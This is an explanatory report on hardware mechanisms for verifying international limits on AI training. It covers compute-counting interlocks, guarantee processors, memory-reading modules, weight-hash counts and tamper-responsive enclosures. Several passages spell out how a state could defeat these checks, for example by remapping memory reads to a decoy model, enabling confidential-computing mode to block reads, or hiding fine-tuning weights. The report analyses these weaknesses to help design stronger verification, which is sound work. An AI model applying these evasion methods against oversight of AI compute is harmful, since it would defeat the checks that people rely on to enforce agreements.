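A developer could try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as "training data". In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the interlock therefore records a hash of all outside data. An auditor can later confirm that the hashed data was ordinary human-made material, or the interlock can accept only data whose hash was registered long before.

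They give an example with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a waiting period of three months. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a developer would have to chain ten runs together, which they estimate would take at least 30 months. For simultaneous runs, they think a delay of a few seconds might be enough, because accelerators that train a model together have to exchange results constantly.

#### Where the count can go wrong

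The scheme assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of the computation its own accelerator performs. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters, the kernels it runs or its power draw. If the count comes from the chip, the interlock no longer treats the accelerator as a black box. The safest alternative is to assume that the chip ran at its maximum speed throughout. Large training runs commonly achieve less than half of that speed, so honest developers would get counts more than twice the true figure.

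The count can also be too low. Some training methods have a model attempt a problem many times and learn only from the successful attempts. If an accelerator generates failed attempts and never sends them on, the operations used to generate them may not appear in the other accelerators' logs.

### What a 72-accelerator rack could do unseen

Any workload that fits inside one rack can keep its traffic on NVLink, which bypasses the network card. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, which is about 115,000 chip-days. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. A rack of 72 H800s, if one existed, would need 4.4 years for the same job.

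Newer chips shorten the training time. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in comparable calculations, so a GB300 rack might take about 21 months. Haranas reports that Amazon's Vera Rubin servers train nearly twice as fast as its GB300 servers, which brings the time down to about 11 months. The model would also fit in a GB300 rack's roughly 20 terabytes of HBM, since training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 11 terabytes for V3's 671 billion parameters.

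The largest training runs use far more computing power than V3 did and are far beyond one rack, but a rack could reach a low limit. If each Blackwell chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rack reaches the 10²⁴-operation threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about 160 days. A rack could also adapt an existing model to a forbidden purpose in much less time, or run a large model for users without any traffic on the scale-out network.

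A count of operations could still work if the parties treated the whole rack as one black box. The cards would calculate the total as if the rack had run at full speed since its last restart, and attach it to all data leaving the rack. This would overcount, and a rack that only served customers for a few months would appear to have passed 10²⁴ operations. Regular restarts would help because they clear the accelerators' memory. A secret training run would have to save its progress somewhere, and if it did so outside the rack, the data would leave through an interlock with the count attached.

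The interlock works only if the data has no other way out. The front-end network, the management network and the drive bays would each need an interlock, a block or a seal. An enclosure would also have to stop the Prover from adding its own card. Even a perfectly accurate count cannot show whether the rack was training a new model or running an old one.

Putting guarantee processors in the NVLink switches would be more thorough, but the processors would have to handle 1.8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell chip, and NVIDIA would have to cooperate. The new Ethernet standard that Kerner describes also covers scale-up networks. If future racks use Ethernet internally, outside developers might be able to build interlocks for them, but this would not help with racks already in use.

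### Trusting the guarantee processor

The Prover's worries about leaks and sabotage also apply to the guarantee processor, while the Verifier worries that the Prover has planted a flaw in it. Under a treaty, both sides may have helped to build the processor.

Petrie and Aarne's main answer is to publish the design. A guarantee processor can be small and simple, and it contains no trade secrets, so experts on both sides could study the plans and compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. Existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could serve as a starting point.

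Even when a finished design is published, experts can miss a subtle weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest either a joint review in which the designers must justify every choice, or a new design that the countries develop together from the start. A joint design would take longer but make it harder to slip in a choice that serves only one side.

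Another option is to run the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The manufacturer doesn't know what the circuits will be, which makes it harder to build in a targeted flaw. The parties can publish the configuration and use different but equivalent versions on different devices, so a hidden flaw that depends on one layout is unlikely to work on the others. An FPGA also has a regular structure, so irregularities might be easier to find in a scan.

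Countries that can't agree on one manufacturer could use processors from several. In one of Petrie and Aarne's versions, three processors from different makers run the same instructions, and the device follows the majority. In a version for two rival blocs, each bloc supplies one processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. This keeps either bloc from falsifying a result alone, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer, since there is no majority to overrule it. For a state that depends on its data centers, the risk of a shutdown may be worse than the risk of some cheating by the other side.

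The part that compares the two outputs also needs protection that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. They think the duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the accelerator's price.

Whoever can change the processor's software can undo all of this. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the processor accept an update only if enough parties have signed it, for example five out of seven. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update could itself change who has a vote. Dalrymple wants to allow rule changes as often as every 10 minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency, but this would leave the owner of the chips almost no time to examine a new rule before it took effect.

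In Dalrymple's original plan, the device would enforce all the rules by itself and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would need nearly flawless hardware and software, and some rules depend on intentions that no chip can measure. They expect early systems to still need physical inspections and a register of where the chips are.

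### Has anyone built one?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working interlock for an AI accelerator, though a company or government could have built one in secret. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the 2024 memo that introduced the idea, forecast convincing prototypes of the overall system by the end of 2025. The only prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention is a sensor that measures power draw. It sits beside the data path, so it is not an interlock. The think tank IFP has called for a three-year program to build a full prototype and lists the interlock among the parts still to be developed.

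The closest product on the market may be Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* (2025), a plug-in card that connects two separate networks. It checks the data passing in each direction, and a security processor controls which software and checking logic the card will load. This is much like an interlock's role, but the card's ports run at 1 gigabit per second, while Nitro v7 is up to 1,600 times faster. The card was designed for isolated networks, not accelerators, and doesn't recompute anything.

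So the abilities exist, but in different products. Amazon's cards are fast enough, and Everfox's card inspects data under the control of a security processor. An early prototype would not need a new chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it from an ordinary programmable network card attached to a leading accelerator, and adding security later. That would be enough to test the least proven part of the design, which is whether a card can read an accelerator's memory quickly and reliably enough to check its calculations.

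## Security modules in a server slot or in place of the management controller

An interlock has to keep up with the network, and a fault in it can halt a training run. A module that only observes the accelerator avoids both problems, because it can take fewer samples if it is slow and the work continues if it breaks. Petrie and Aarne discuss putting such a module in a spare PCIe slot or in the management controller's socket in existing servers. The module would need a processor, a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a protected key to sign its records.

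### A card that reads the accelerator's memory

A card in a PCIe slot would read HBM by direct memory access. NVIDIA calls this feature GPUDirect RDMA, and its usual purpose is to let network cards exchange data with a GPU without going through the host's memory. NVIDIA (2025) has published reference code for it on the Grace Blackwell platform, which includes the GB200. The code is for NVIDIA's own ConnectX-8 network card, so the developer of a verification card would have to write a driver and test the connection.

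In a GB200 or Vera Rubin tray, the card would go in a drive bay. The four PCIe lanes of a GB200 bay carry about 16 GB/s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a B200 as 183 GB, so one card could copy a single accelerator's memory in about 11 seconds, or the memory of all four accelerators in a GB200 tray in about 46 seconds. The reads would use only about 0.2 percent of a chip's memory bandwidth, so they would hardly slow its work.

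The card can't switch anything off, but it may be able to do harm. Direct memory access lets a card write as well as read, so a malicious card could change a model's weights. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes research by the security firm Eclypsium, which warns that tampering with a server's firmware, management processors or attached devices could bias a model, for example toward writing insecure code. A card that a rival state helped to design is one such attached device. The server's access controls can limit what the card reaches, but the Prover operates them and could also use them to decide what the card reads.

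### A replacement for the management controller

Most servers have the management controller built into the motherboard, so replacing it means replacing the board. The GB200's plug-in controller uses the electrical connections of the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard but is 10 percent smaller than the standard size, so a verification module would have to match NVIDIA's size. NVIDIA builds the Vera Rubin rack on a later generation of the same rack design, so the same module might work there with few changes.

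A technician who logs in to a management controller can use the server as if sitting at its keyboard, update its firmware and cut its power, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The controller can also read each GPU's temperature and performance counters. The counters would interest a Verifier most, because they can show how many operations a chip has performed and how heavily it has used its memory. Petrie and Aarne think it might also be possible to let the module read HBM, since it connects over PCIe.

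The Prover would probably object to this access more than to a card in a drive bay, because a controller built by the Verifier could watch the screen or replace the firmware of every server in the building. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor only part of a component. The operator could then keep its own controller, and the Verifier's chip on the same module would have a few read-only connections and perhaps control of the power switch.

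With the power switch, the module could turn off a tray of four accelerators. But technicians can easily swap these parts, so a state that left the agreement could reinstall its old controllers. The switch would therefore also need a tamper-responsive enclosure.

### How the Prover could falsify the readings

The Prover could falsify a memory read at several points. The read starts at the card and passes through a PCIe switch or the host processor to the GPU. There, a table set up by the driver maps the requested address to a part of HBM. The Prover could alter this table so that the card reads an idle copy of a permitted model. It could also have the host answer the read from host memory. The card probably could not detect this from the delay, because the PCIe link is much slower than either kind of memory.

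Both tricks are software changes. The Prover can copy them to every server overnight without opening any of the machines, so random inspections for physical tampering would not find them. The Verifier would need evidence that every host runs an approved driver. Secure boot and signed measurements could supply some of that evidence. The Prover would then need a physical attack, such as a device that intercepts the card's requests.

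NVIDIA and Eclypsium demonstrated such a compromise, which *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes as invisible to traditional security controls. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine, which an outside hacker has to break into but a Prover already owns.

### Confidential computing and memory reads

An operator can also block the reads openly by turning on NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. Petrie and Aarne noted this in April 2025, and that November the *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) still listed GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still described direct memory transfers between servers as structurally harder in this mode. So the block probably still applies to Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell.

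It is unclear whether the restriction applies to Vera Rubin. NVIDIA advertises rack-wide protection, but that doesn't establish whether another company's card can read the memory. Petrie and Aarne thought NVIDIA might have to lift the restriction, because confidential work across many servers is inefficient if network cards can't reach the GPUs' memory directly. However, NVIDIA could exempt its own network cards and keep blocking everyone else's.

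A replacement management controller would lose most of its readings too. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode the GPU closes every path to customers' data and leaves the controller with only basic health information. The mode also disables the performance counters. The replacement controller would still have the server's power readings and the off switch.

Turning the mode on reduces performance fairly little. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed for inference (running a finished model), although the accompanying measurements show throughput losses between 1 and 7.5 percent. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs. A cloud company also has a good reason to use the mode, since its customers want privacy.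 The Verifier would notice that its reads were failing, but it could not tell a careful operator from a cheating one. An agreement could ban the mode, but the parties would then lose the attestations it provides.

In the long run, the same technology might make the readings more trustworthy. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP, a protocol that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a PCIe device, such as a GPU, to its protected environment and encrypt the link between them. If NVIDIA extended this to verification cards, the GPU could encrypt its replies for the card, so no component in between could alter them undetected. This would also require a compatible host processor and PCIe switches that pass the encrypted traffic through.

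### Counting the different sets of weights

Suppose an agreement bans training but allows inference. Training changes a model's weights at every step, while inference leaves them the same. A module could therefore hash the weights from time to time and record the hashes. The chip is probably training a model if nearly every hash is new, and probably running finished models if the same few hashes keep coming back.

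For example, a module that reads each chip every ten minutes takes 4,320 readings in 30 days. It would record one distinct hash for a chip that served a single model all month, and 4,320 for a chip that trained a model with an update every ten seconds. If an operator switched between 20 models, the module would record 20 distinct hashes, as long as the operator always loaded each model in the same form. At 32 bytes per hash, the full list takes less than 140 kilobytes. The share of readings that produce a new hash is a better test than the number of distinct hashes, because a module that takes few readings can only record few hashes.

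The idea derives from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which Yonadav Shavit proposed the memory snapshots that Petrie and Aarne would use for audits. Counting hashes answers a simpler question than an audit does and reveals much less about the model. It also tolerates slow reads. If the weights change while the module is copying them, the mixed copy still gives a new hash, although it would confuse an auditor trying to reproduce the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on the chip as medium in feasibility, estimates that it would take one to five years, and describes it as worth attempting with existing chips.

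If the weights are hashed outside the chip package, a training run could look just like inference. One version of the proposal adds a microcontroller to the circuit board to hash the weights on their way to the die. But the accelerator usually loads the starting weights once and then updates them in HBM, which sits in the same package as the die. The microcontroller could therefore hash the starting weights and miss the thousands of updates that follow.

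The module therefore has to read HBM itself, or code inside the GPU has to do the hashing. According to a description cited by Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, a small control processor on the die, has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware on this processor could hash the weights without sending them through components that the Prover might have rigged. NVIDIA would have to sign that firmware, and outsiders can't easily audit it on a closed design. Petrie and colleagues suggest encouraging NVIDIA to publish the processor's design.

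### What would fool the hash count

The module needs the weights' location in memory, which varies between programs, and much of the other memory changes constantly even during inference. If the module relies on the Prover for the location, the Prover can keep an unchanging model there and train another one in the remaining memory. In Shavit's more invasive alternative, a server trusted by the Verifier checks and signs all the code that runs on the chip, including where it stores the weights. The Verifier would then be inspecting the Prover's programs, which the hashes were meant to avoid.

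Reading all of the memory makes a decoy less practical, because an unchanging model that fills half the memory leaves only half for training. But a Prover that controls the path could save a copy of what the module reads and return it at the next reading. Shavit also warns that predictable readings would let the Prover swap in false weights beforehand, so the module has to read the memory at random times.

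A module could miss some training even if all its readings were accurate. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, developers adapt a model by training a small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the base model does not change from step to step, so a module that hashed only the base model would record the same hash throughout the training. The Prover could keep the added weights elsewhere in memory.

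Training by trial and error is also hard to classify. Some chips run inference to generate attempts at a problem, and others use the results to update the model. The weights on the inference chips change only when a new version arrives. If that happens once an hour, the module in the example would find about 720 different hashes in a month, or one new hash in every six readings. Chips that write training data for a future model may never change their weights.

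The test can also raise false alarms. A cloud company that hosts thousands of customized models may load a new set of weights every few minutes. Changing even one bit changes a hash, so the same model will have a different hash if it is stored at a different numerical precision or divided differently among the chips. Companies could register their models' hashes in advance, but a Verifier would still have to investigate many cases by hand.

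### Which generations a change could still reach

Slot modules can go into existing servers, but a new microcontroller on the accelerator's own board has to fit NVIDIA's production schedule. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is due in 2028. By rough industry estimates, changing a die takes more than two years, adding a microcontroller to a board takes a few months, and changing software or firmware takes one or two months. On these estimates, a board-level change could still make it into Feynman, but a die-level change begun in December 2026 would probably be too late. Petrie and Aarne cite a longer estimate of about three years for major changes to a chip's architecture.

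Rubin is already in full production, so the earliest boards will not have new hardware. Software changes could still reach most Rubin chips, because NVIDIA can add them late in production or send them to chips already in use. A board-level change could reach the later batches, because production continues for years.

These estimates mainly cover the engineering. They assume that NVIDIA agrees to make the change and that someone has already decided what the microcontroller should do. Some board changes would take longer, particularly any that affect memory, which is in short supply. Two rival states would also need time to review the design. A few months is therefore plausible for a prototype or a domestic program, but optimistic for a treaty.

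### When weaker evidence is enough

These modules look most useful for domestic regulation. A regulator can require approved drivers, visit without notice and punish a company whose modules stop communicating. It could also start with the largest data centers and replace the modules later if something better became available.

In an agreement between states, the case for security modules is strongest in the first months, before anyone has built a working interlock. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent sources of data, so that an attacker must falsify all of them consistently. If a module reported inference while power draw and network traffic suggested training, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

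Evidence of training also deserves more trust than evidence of inference. If a module finds thousands of different sets of weights, the Prover should have to explain them, because it had no reason to fake that result. If the module finds only one set, the chip may be running a finished model, or the Prover may be feeding the module a copy of one. A state should therefore not make important concessions in return for reports of inference from unsealed servers.

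## Sealed cryptographic modules: the enclosures that already exist

Banks and governments have kept their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules for decades. These small, sealed computers use the keys on their owner's behalf, for example to check the PINs that customers enter at cash machines. They keep the keys inside and erase them if someone tries to break in. A verification device would need the same protection for the key that signs its records, so these modules are the best available evidence of what a secure enclosure can do.

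### Mesh, sensors and battery

The simplest modules rely on a switch under the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes an Amazon module with a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers key erasure. An attacker who drilled through the side of such a case might not trip the switch.

A conductive mesh is much harder to avoid. It is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth across a sheet, which the manufacturer wraps around the whole circuit. A monitoring circuit measures the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that cuts the conductor or pushes two tracks together changes the reading and sets off the alarm. Finer tracks allow the mesh to detect smaller holes.

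Other sensors guard against attacks that leave the mesh intact. IBM's 4767, a security module on a PCIe card, also monitors voltage and temperature. A sudden change in voltage can make a processor skip a security check. Very cold memory chips keep their contents longer after a power cut, which could give an attacker time to read the keys. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation and lasers. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the alarm independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part.

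When the alarm goes off, the module erases its keys. This is fast because the keys are small and sit in memory that needs constant power. Any data in the module that was encrypted with these keys becomes unreadable. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can look into any device that stops sending it.

The sensors also need a battery to keep them running if an attacker unplugs the module. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the battery causes many of the technology's problems. It adds weight, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. The monitoring circuit also has to use very little power, which limits how sensitively it can measure the mesh. Obermaier and Immler had helped to design a battery-free alternative, so they were not neutral, but a Verifier with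 thousands of devices to ship and store would face the same problems.

### An enclosure that produces its own key

The alternative uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. B-TREPID, the design that Obermaier and Immler worked on, is an envelope whose mesh serves as the PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes the envelope as 18.5 by 9 centimeters and about 0.3 millimeters thick. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, separated by an insulating film. The electrodes are 0.1 millimeters wide and 0.1 millimeters apart.

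Each electrode in one layer crosses all 16 in the other, and each crossing acts as a tiny capacitor. Small irregularities in the copper and the film make every capacitor slightly different. The module turns these differences into a key each time it starts:

1. It checks the mesh for cuts and short circuits.
2. It compares pairs of capacitors, which cancels out variations common to the whole envelope. This yields 128 values and takes about 50 milliseconds.
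3. It rounds the values, corrects small errors and computes the key from the result.
4. It uses the key to decrypt its other keys and its firmware.

The key doesn't exist anywhere while the module is off, so no battery is needed to protect it. If someone drills through the envelope, some of the 128 values change and the module can no longer compute the right key. Garb and colleagues estimate that the values contain at most 560 bits of information. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide destroys two electrodes and removes 80 bits, which leaves an attacker with about 10²⁴ possibilities to try.

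However, the error correction in step 3, which the module needs because the values drift with temperature, can also correct the changes that an attack causes. Garb and colleagues analyzed measurements from 50 envelopes and from 115 units of a later version. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* introduced that version, which covers only one side of the circuit board. Its values had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a very small unit of capacitance), and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 1.7 femtofarads. At 60°C, most values were within about 9 femtofarads of their level at 20°C, but some had shifted by 20. A code strong enough to correct such shifts might also correct the effects of a small hole.

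Garb and colleagues designed a code that corrects the drift without giving an attacker enough information to recover the key. In simulations, it achieved 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret. This is a good result for a difficult problem, though modern encryption usually aims for at least 128 bits. An enclosure around accelerators would also have to handle much more heat than one around a small circuit board.

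A PUF enclosure has another weakness while the module is running, because the key is then in memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. They also note that an attacker might read the key from the wires and registers it passes through. The designs in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) therefore include faster detection during operation, which doesn't need a battery because the module already has power.

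To disable an accelerator as well, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the key to encrypt firmware that the accelerator can't run without. But every accelerator of the same type needs similar firmware, so a state could unlock all its chips with one unencrypted copy, perhaps obtained from a single employee of the manufacturer.

### Detecting intruders by radio

A mesh suits a small module, but it is expensive to wrap around a server, and nobody can reseal it after opening it for a repair. Staat and colleagues propose using radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits a signal, and another receives it after it bounces off the walls and components. Anything that enters the case or moves inside it changes the received signal. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken in a trusted setting and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount.

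Staat and colleagues tested this with a robot that pushed metal needles through small holes in a lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside. A working server is harder to monitor because its fans and temperature changes also affect the signal. In a test on one over 10 days, the system reliably detected needles 1 millimeter thick at a depth of 40 millimeters. This makes it less sensitive than a fine mesh. Some parts of a server may also need extra antennas because the signal hardly reaches them. Petrie and Aarne add that the tests used only metal probes.

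The radio system still needs a battery and has to treat any loss of power as a possible attack. Its main advantage is that engineers can add it to an existing server. They can also open the case for a repair and record a new reference afterward. Under a treaty, the Verifier would have to control the recording, because otherwise a Prover could tamper with the server and then record a new reference that makes the altered server look normal.

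The 2021 design assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would change the signal. Staat later worked with a team that questioned this assumption in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a determined attacker could copy or simulate the machine and then transmit a false signal to hide the break-in. This would be easier for a Prover than for most attackers, since it may own thousands of identical servers to practice on.

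The solution is to put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector has two settings, so the panel has about 10¹⁹ possible configurations, each of which changes how the waves travel. The system records references for a set of configurations in advance and switches between them. An attacker who doesn't know the current configuration can't work out which false signal to send.

In their tests on a desktop computer, the system detected a 0.3-millimeter needle at all 250 positions when using 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum. Regulators may not allow such a wide signal. With only 20 megahertz, the system missed 77 percent of the insertions, and 50 random configurations of the panel at the same frequency gave miss rates between 36 and 70 percent. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues report that tuning the panel can make 20 megahertz sufficient. However, they set the alarm threshold at the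 largest disturbance they had measured in the untouched computer, so the experiment could not show how many false alarms the system would give over several years.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of devices grows. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a bank with 20 modules would have to replace one about every six months, while an AI data center with 10,000 would lose nearly three a day.

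### What FIPS 140 level 4 covers

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Independent laboratories test each product, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results. From level 3 upward, a module has to detect physical attacks and erase its keys. A simple design can be enough for level 3, and Amazon's module with the internal switch meets that level for physical security. A level 4 module must detect attempts to get in from any direction and be protected against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

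The older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, did not require tests against non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a module's power draw. The current version, FIPS 140-3, adds such tests at the higher levels, according to Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for IBM's latest card, the 4770, lists "N/A" under "Mitigation of Other Attacks". The card may well have further defenses, but the certification doesn't cover them.

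A certificate applies only to particular combinations of hardware and firmware. IBM's security policy for the 4770, which the certification database sec-certs reproduces, doesn't allow firmware updates. That would be awkward for flexHEG, whose rules are meant to change. A module can pass level 4 by erasing its keys, without disabling the rest of its hardware.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, a small Brooklyn company. IBM's devices are cards that plug into a server. Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, according to NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), has a level 4 enclosure and erases its keys immediately after physical tampering. The company also sells the ENFORCER SRX1, and its business partner HashiCorp advertises the SRX1 on its *Private Machines* page as the first level 4 server ready for cloud use. This is marketing, but it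 suggests that level 4 protection can extend to a whole server.

These certificates have since expired. IBM's 4767, 4768 and 4769 had all reached level 4, but NIST's *Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410* and *Certificate #4079* now have "historical" status. Every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate became historical on September 21, 2026. The modules still work, but according to Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, federal agencies should not include them in new purchases.

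IBM has applied for certification under the new version. NIST's *Modules In Process List* of November 30, 2026 shows two versions of the 4770 under review. Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It is not among the 172 products that NIST now displays. It may be one of another 9 that NIST keeps hidden, it may have passed, or the company may have withdrawn it.

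### The attack record

Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the level 4 devices on sale in 2025, though researchers did break an older IBM coprocessor. In the best-known attack of this kind, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 in 2001 with about $1,000 of equipment and some insider access. They exploited a flaw in the commands of the module's banking software and didn't need to open the enclosure.

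A version of the 4758 received a level 4 rating for physical security in 2000, although its overall rating was level 3, according to a copy of the NIST record at Cryptsoft. Staat and colleagues cite an analysis by the security researcher Ross Anderson that found the enclosure gave good protection against physical attacks. A guarantee processor could still fail in the same way as the 4758, because it too would have to accept commands from people who might want to cheat. Its software would therefore matter as much as the mesh.

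The lack of a public break since then is only moderate evidence of strong physical security. Thieves have had good reason to attack these modules, which protect large amounts of money. But most thieves would look for an easier way in, and a state that found a way through the mesh would keep it secret. Independent researchers probably have less opportunity to study these modules than to study ordinary server processors.

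The manufacturers also keep their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to attackers having more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography. The secrecy makes an attack more expensive, but a treaty would remove much of it because the Prover would insist on examining the design. The Prover could then use what it learned to plan an attack, so an enclosure for use between states has to remain secure after the other side has studied it, and IBM's record can't establish that.

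The attackers would also be stronger than a bank's usual opponents. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, write that protection for AI hardware may have to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. They also mention rumors of US government projects with more advanced defenses.

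For verification, the cost per device and how often the attack fails matter more than whether a state can open one module in a laboratory. If a state's method works nine times out of ten, it would have to attack about 1,110 modules to extract the keys from 1,000, and would accidentally erase about 110. If the state has 10,000 modules and 1 percent normally fail each year, inspectors would find about 210 dead modules instead of 100, and would have good reason to investigate. But a state that needed the keys from only ten modules would erase about one, and inspectors would have no reason to suspect an attack.

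## Sealing AI chips, trays or racks in an enclosure

A sealed cryptographic module contains one small circuit that gives off little heat, and a bank can replace the whole module when it fails. AI servers, by contrast, run hot (Petrie and Aarne put the heat from a single NVIDIA B200 at up to 1,200 watts), and technicians regularly have to open them. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and think that adapting this protection to AI hardware may take substantial work.

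### Getting the heat out

In a liquid-cooled server, a metal block called a cold plate sits on each chip, and liquid flowing through the block carries the heat away. The enclosure's wall can run between the chip and the cold plate or surround both.

An enclosure wall that the chip's heat passes through has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it equals the heat flow times the thickness, divided by the area times the material's conductivity. Suppose the B200's 1,200 watts leave the chip through 16 square centimeters. To carry that heat, a plastic film 0.3 millimeters thick, about the same as the B-TREPID envelope, would need a temperature difference of more than 1,000°C, and the chip would burn out long before that. The same thickness of aluminum nitride, a ceramic used in electronics, would need only about 1°C, plus a few degrees for the extra joint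 between layers. Such a wall is therefore physically possible, but the detection mesh would have to be part of a ceramic plate that fits one particular chip.

An enclosure around both the chip and its cooler must let heat out, and with air cooling this requires large openings. If the air warms by 15°C and moves at 5 meters per second, each B200 needs an opening of about 130 square centimeters, nearly the size of a postcard. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metal-coated foam and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. The foam would leave no straight path for a tool, but it would slow the air, so the server would need stronger fans or even larger openings.

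Water carries far more heat than air. If it warms by 10°C, a B200 needs about 1.7 liters per minute, which fits through a tube 5 millimeters wide. The four accelerators in a GB200 tray could share a pipe about 1 centimeter wide, with a second for the return flow. A probe could still fit through, so Petrie and Aarne would consider putting a porous barrier inside the pipe, which operators would have to keep from clogging.

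A closed loop avoids the opening. Liquid circulates inside the enclosure and passes its heat through a metal surface to a second stream of liquid outside. This looks like the most secure option, but nobody can repair the pump inside without breaking the seal. The heat exchanger also needs a temperature difference between the two streams, so the building has to supply slightly cooler water.

The liquid options suit current racks. The GB200 NVL72 already depends on liquid cooling to fit its chips so close together, and pipes run into every tray. Many liquid-cooled data centers also use heat exchangers to keep the racks' coolant separate from the building's water, so a closed loop around a whole rack would be a fairly small change. However, cold plates cool only the parts they touch, so any drives, network cards or power converters that rely on fans would need their own cold plates in an airtight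 enclosure.

Older servers are harder to seal because many are cooled by fans and need larger openings for airflow. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that most data centers still cooled their chips with fans, so the H100s and other older chips that would benefit most from added hardware are often in such servers.

### From a single chip to a whole building

A larger enclosure is usually quicker to develop because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Racks also come in standard sizes. The GB200 rack, for example, follows the published MGX standard, so one enclosure design could fit racks from several manufacturers. But a larger enclosure has more surface to protect, and an attacker who gets through it reaches more accelerators at once.

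| Enclosure | Accelerators inside (GB200) | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Attackers need very fine tools | Needs a new design for each chip |
| Board | 2 | Also protects the link to the host processor | Has to fit a crowded board |
| Tray | 4 | Technicians can swap it unopened | NVLink cables leave the enclosure |
| Rack | 72 | NVLink stays inside | Something fails every month or two |
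| Building | Thousands | Servers need no changes | People go in and out every day |

To alter a sealed chip, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and add connections on a finished chip. Common versions can edit details as small as about 7 nanometers, which is precise enough for current chips, according to jonathan h, who has recruited engineers on the forum LessWrong for the enclosure company TamperSec. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put the sealed chip inside a larger enclosure, which would make it harder to get the machine into position.

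Where the enclosure wall sits also determines what has to be encrypted, because an attacker can read any unencrypted data that crosses it. Sealing GB200 trays individually would leave the NVLink cables between them exposed. This matters less for Vera Rubin racks, which encrypt their NVLink traffic, according to VentureBeat. With older racks, the parties would have to either enclose the whole rack or accept that someone could tap the cables.

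In their Oxford analysis, Harack and colleagues pay particular attention to enclosures larger than a chip but smaller than a building. One such enclosure would hold a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that train or run a model together. A pod could send all its traffic through a single gateway machine, where the Verifier's equipment would check it. Harack and colleagues would also leave a few feet of empty space around each pod so that nearby equipment can't easily pick up its electrical or acoustic signals. Because a pod does a complete job, such as one step of training, its records are easier to interpret than those of a single chip.

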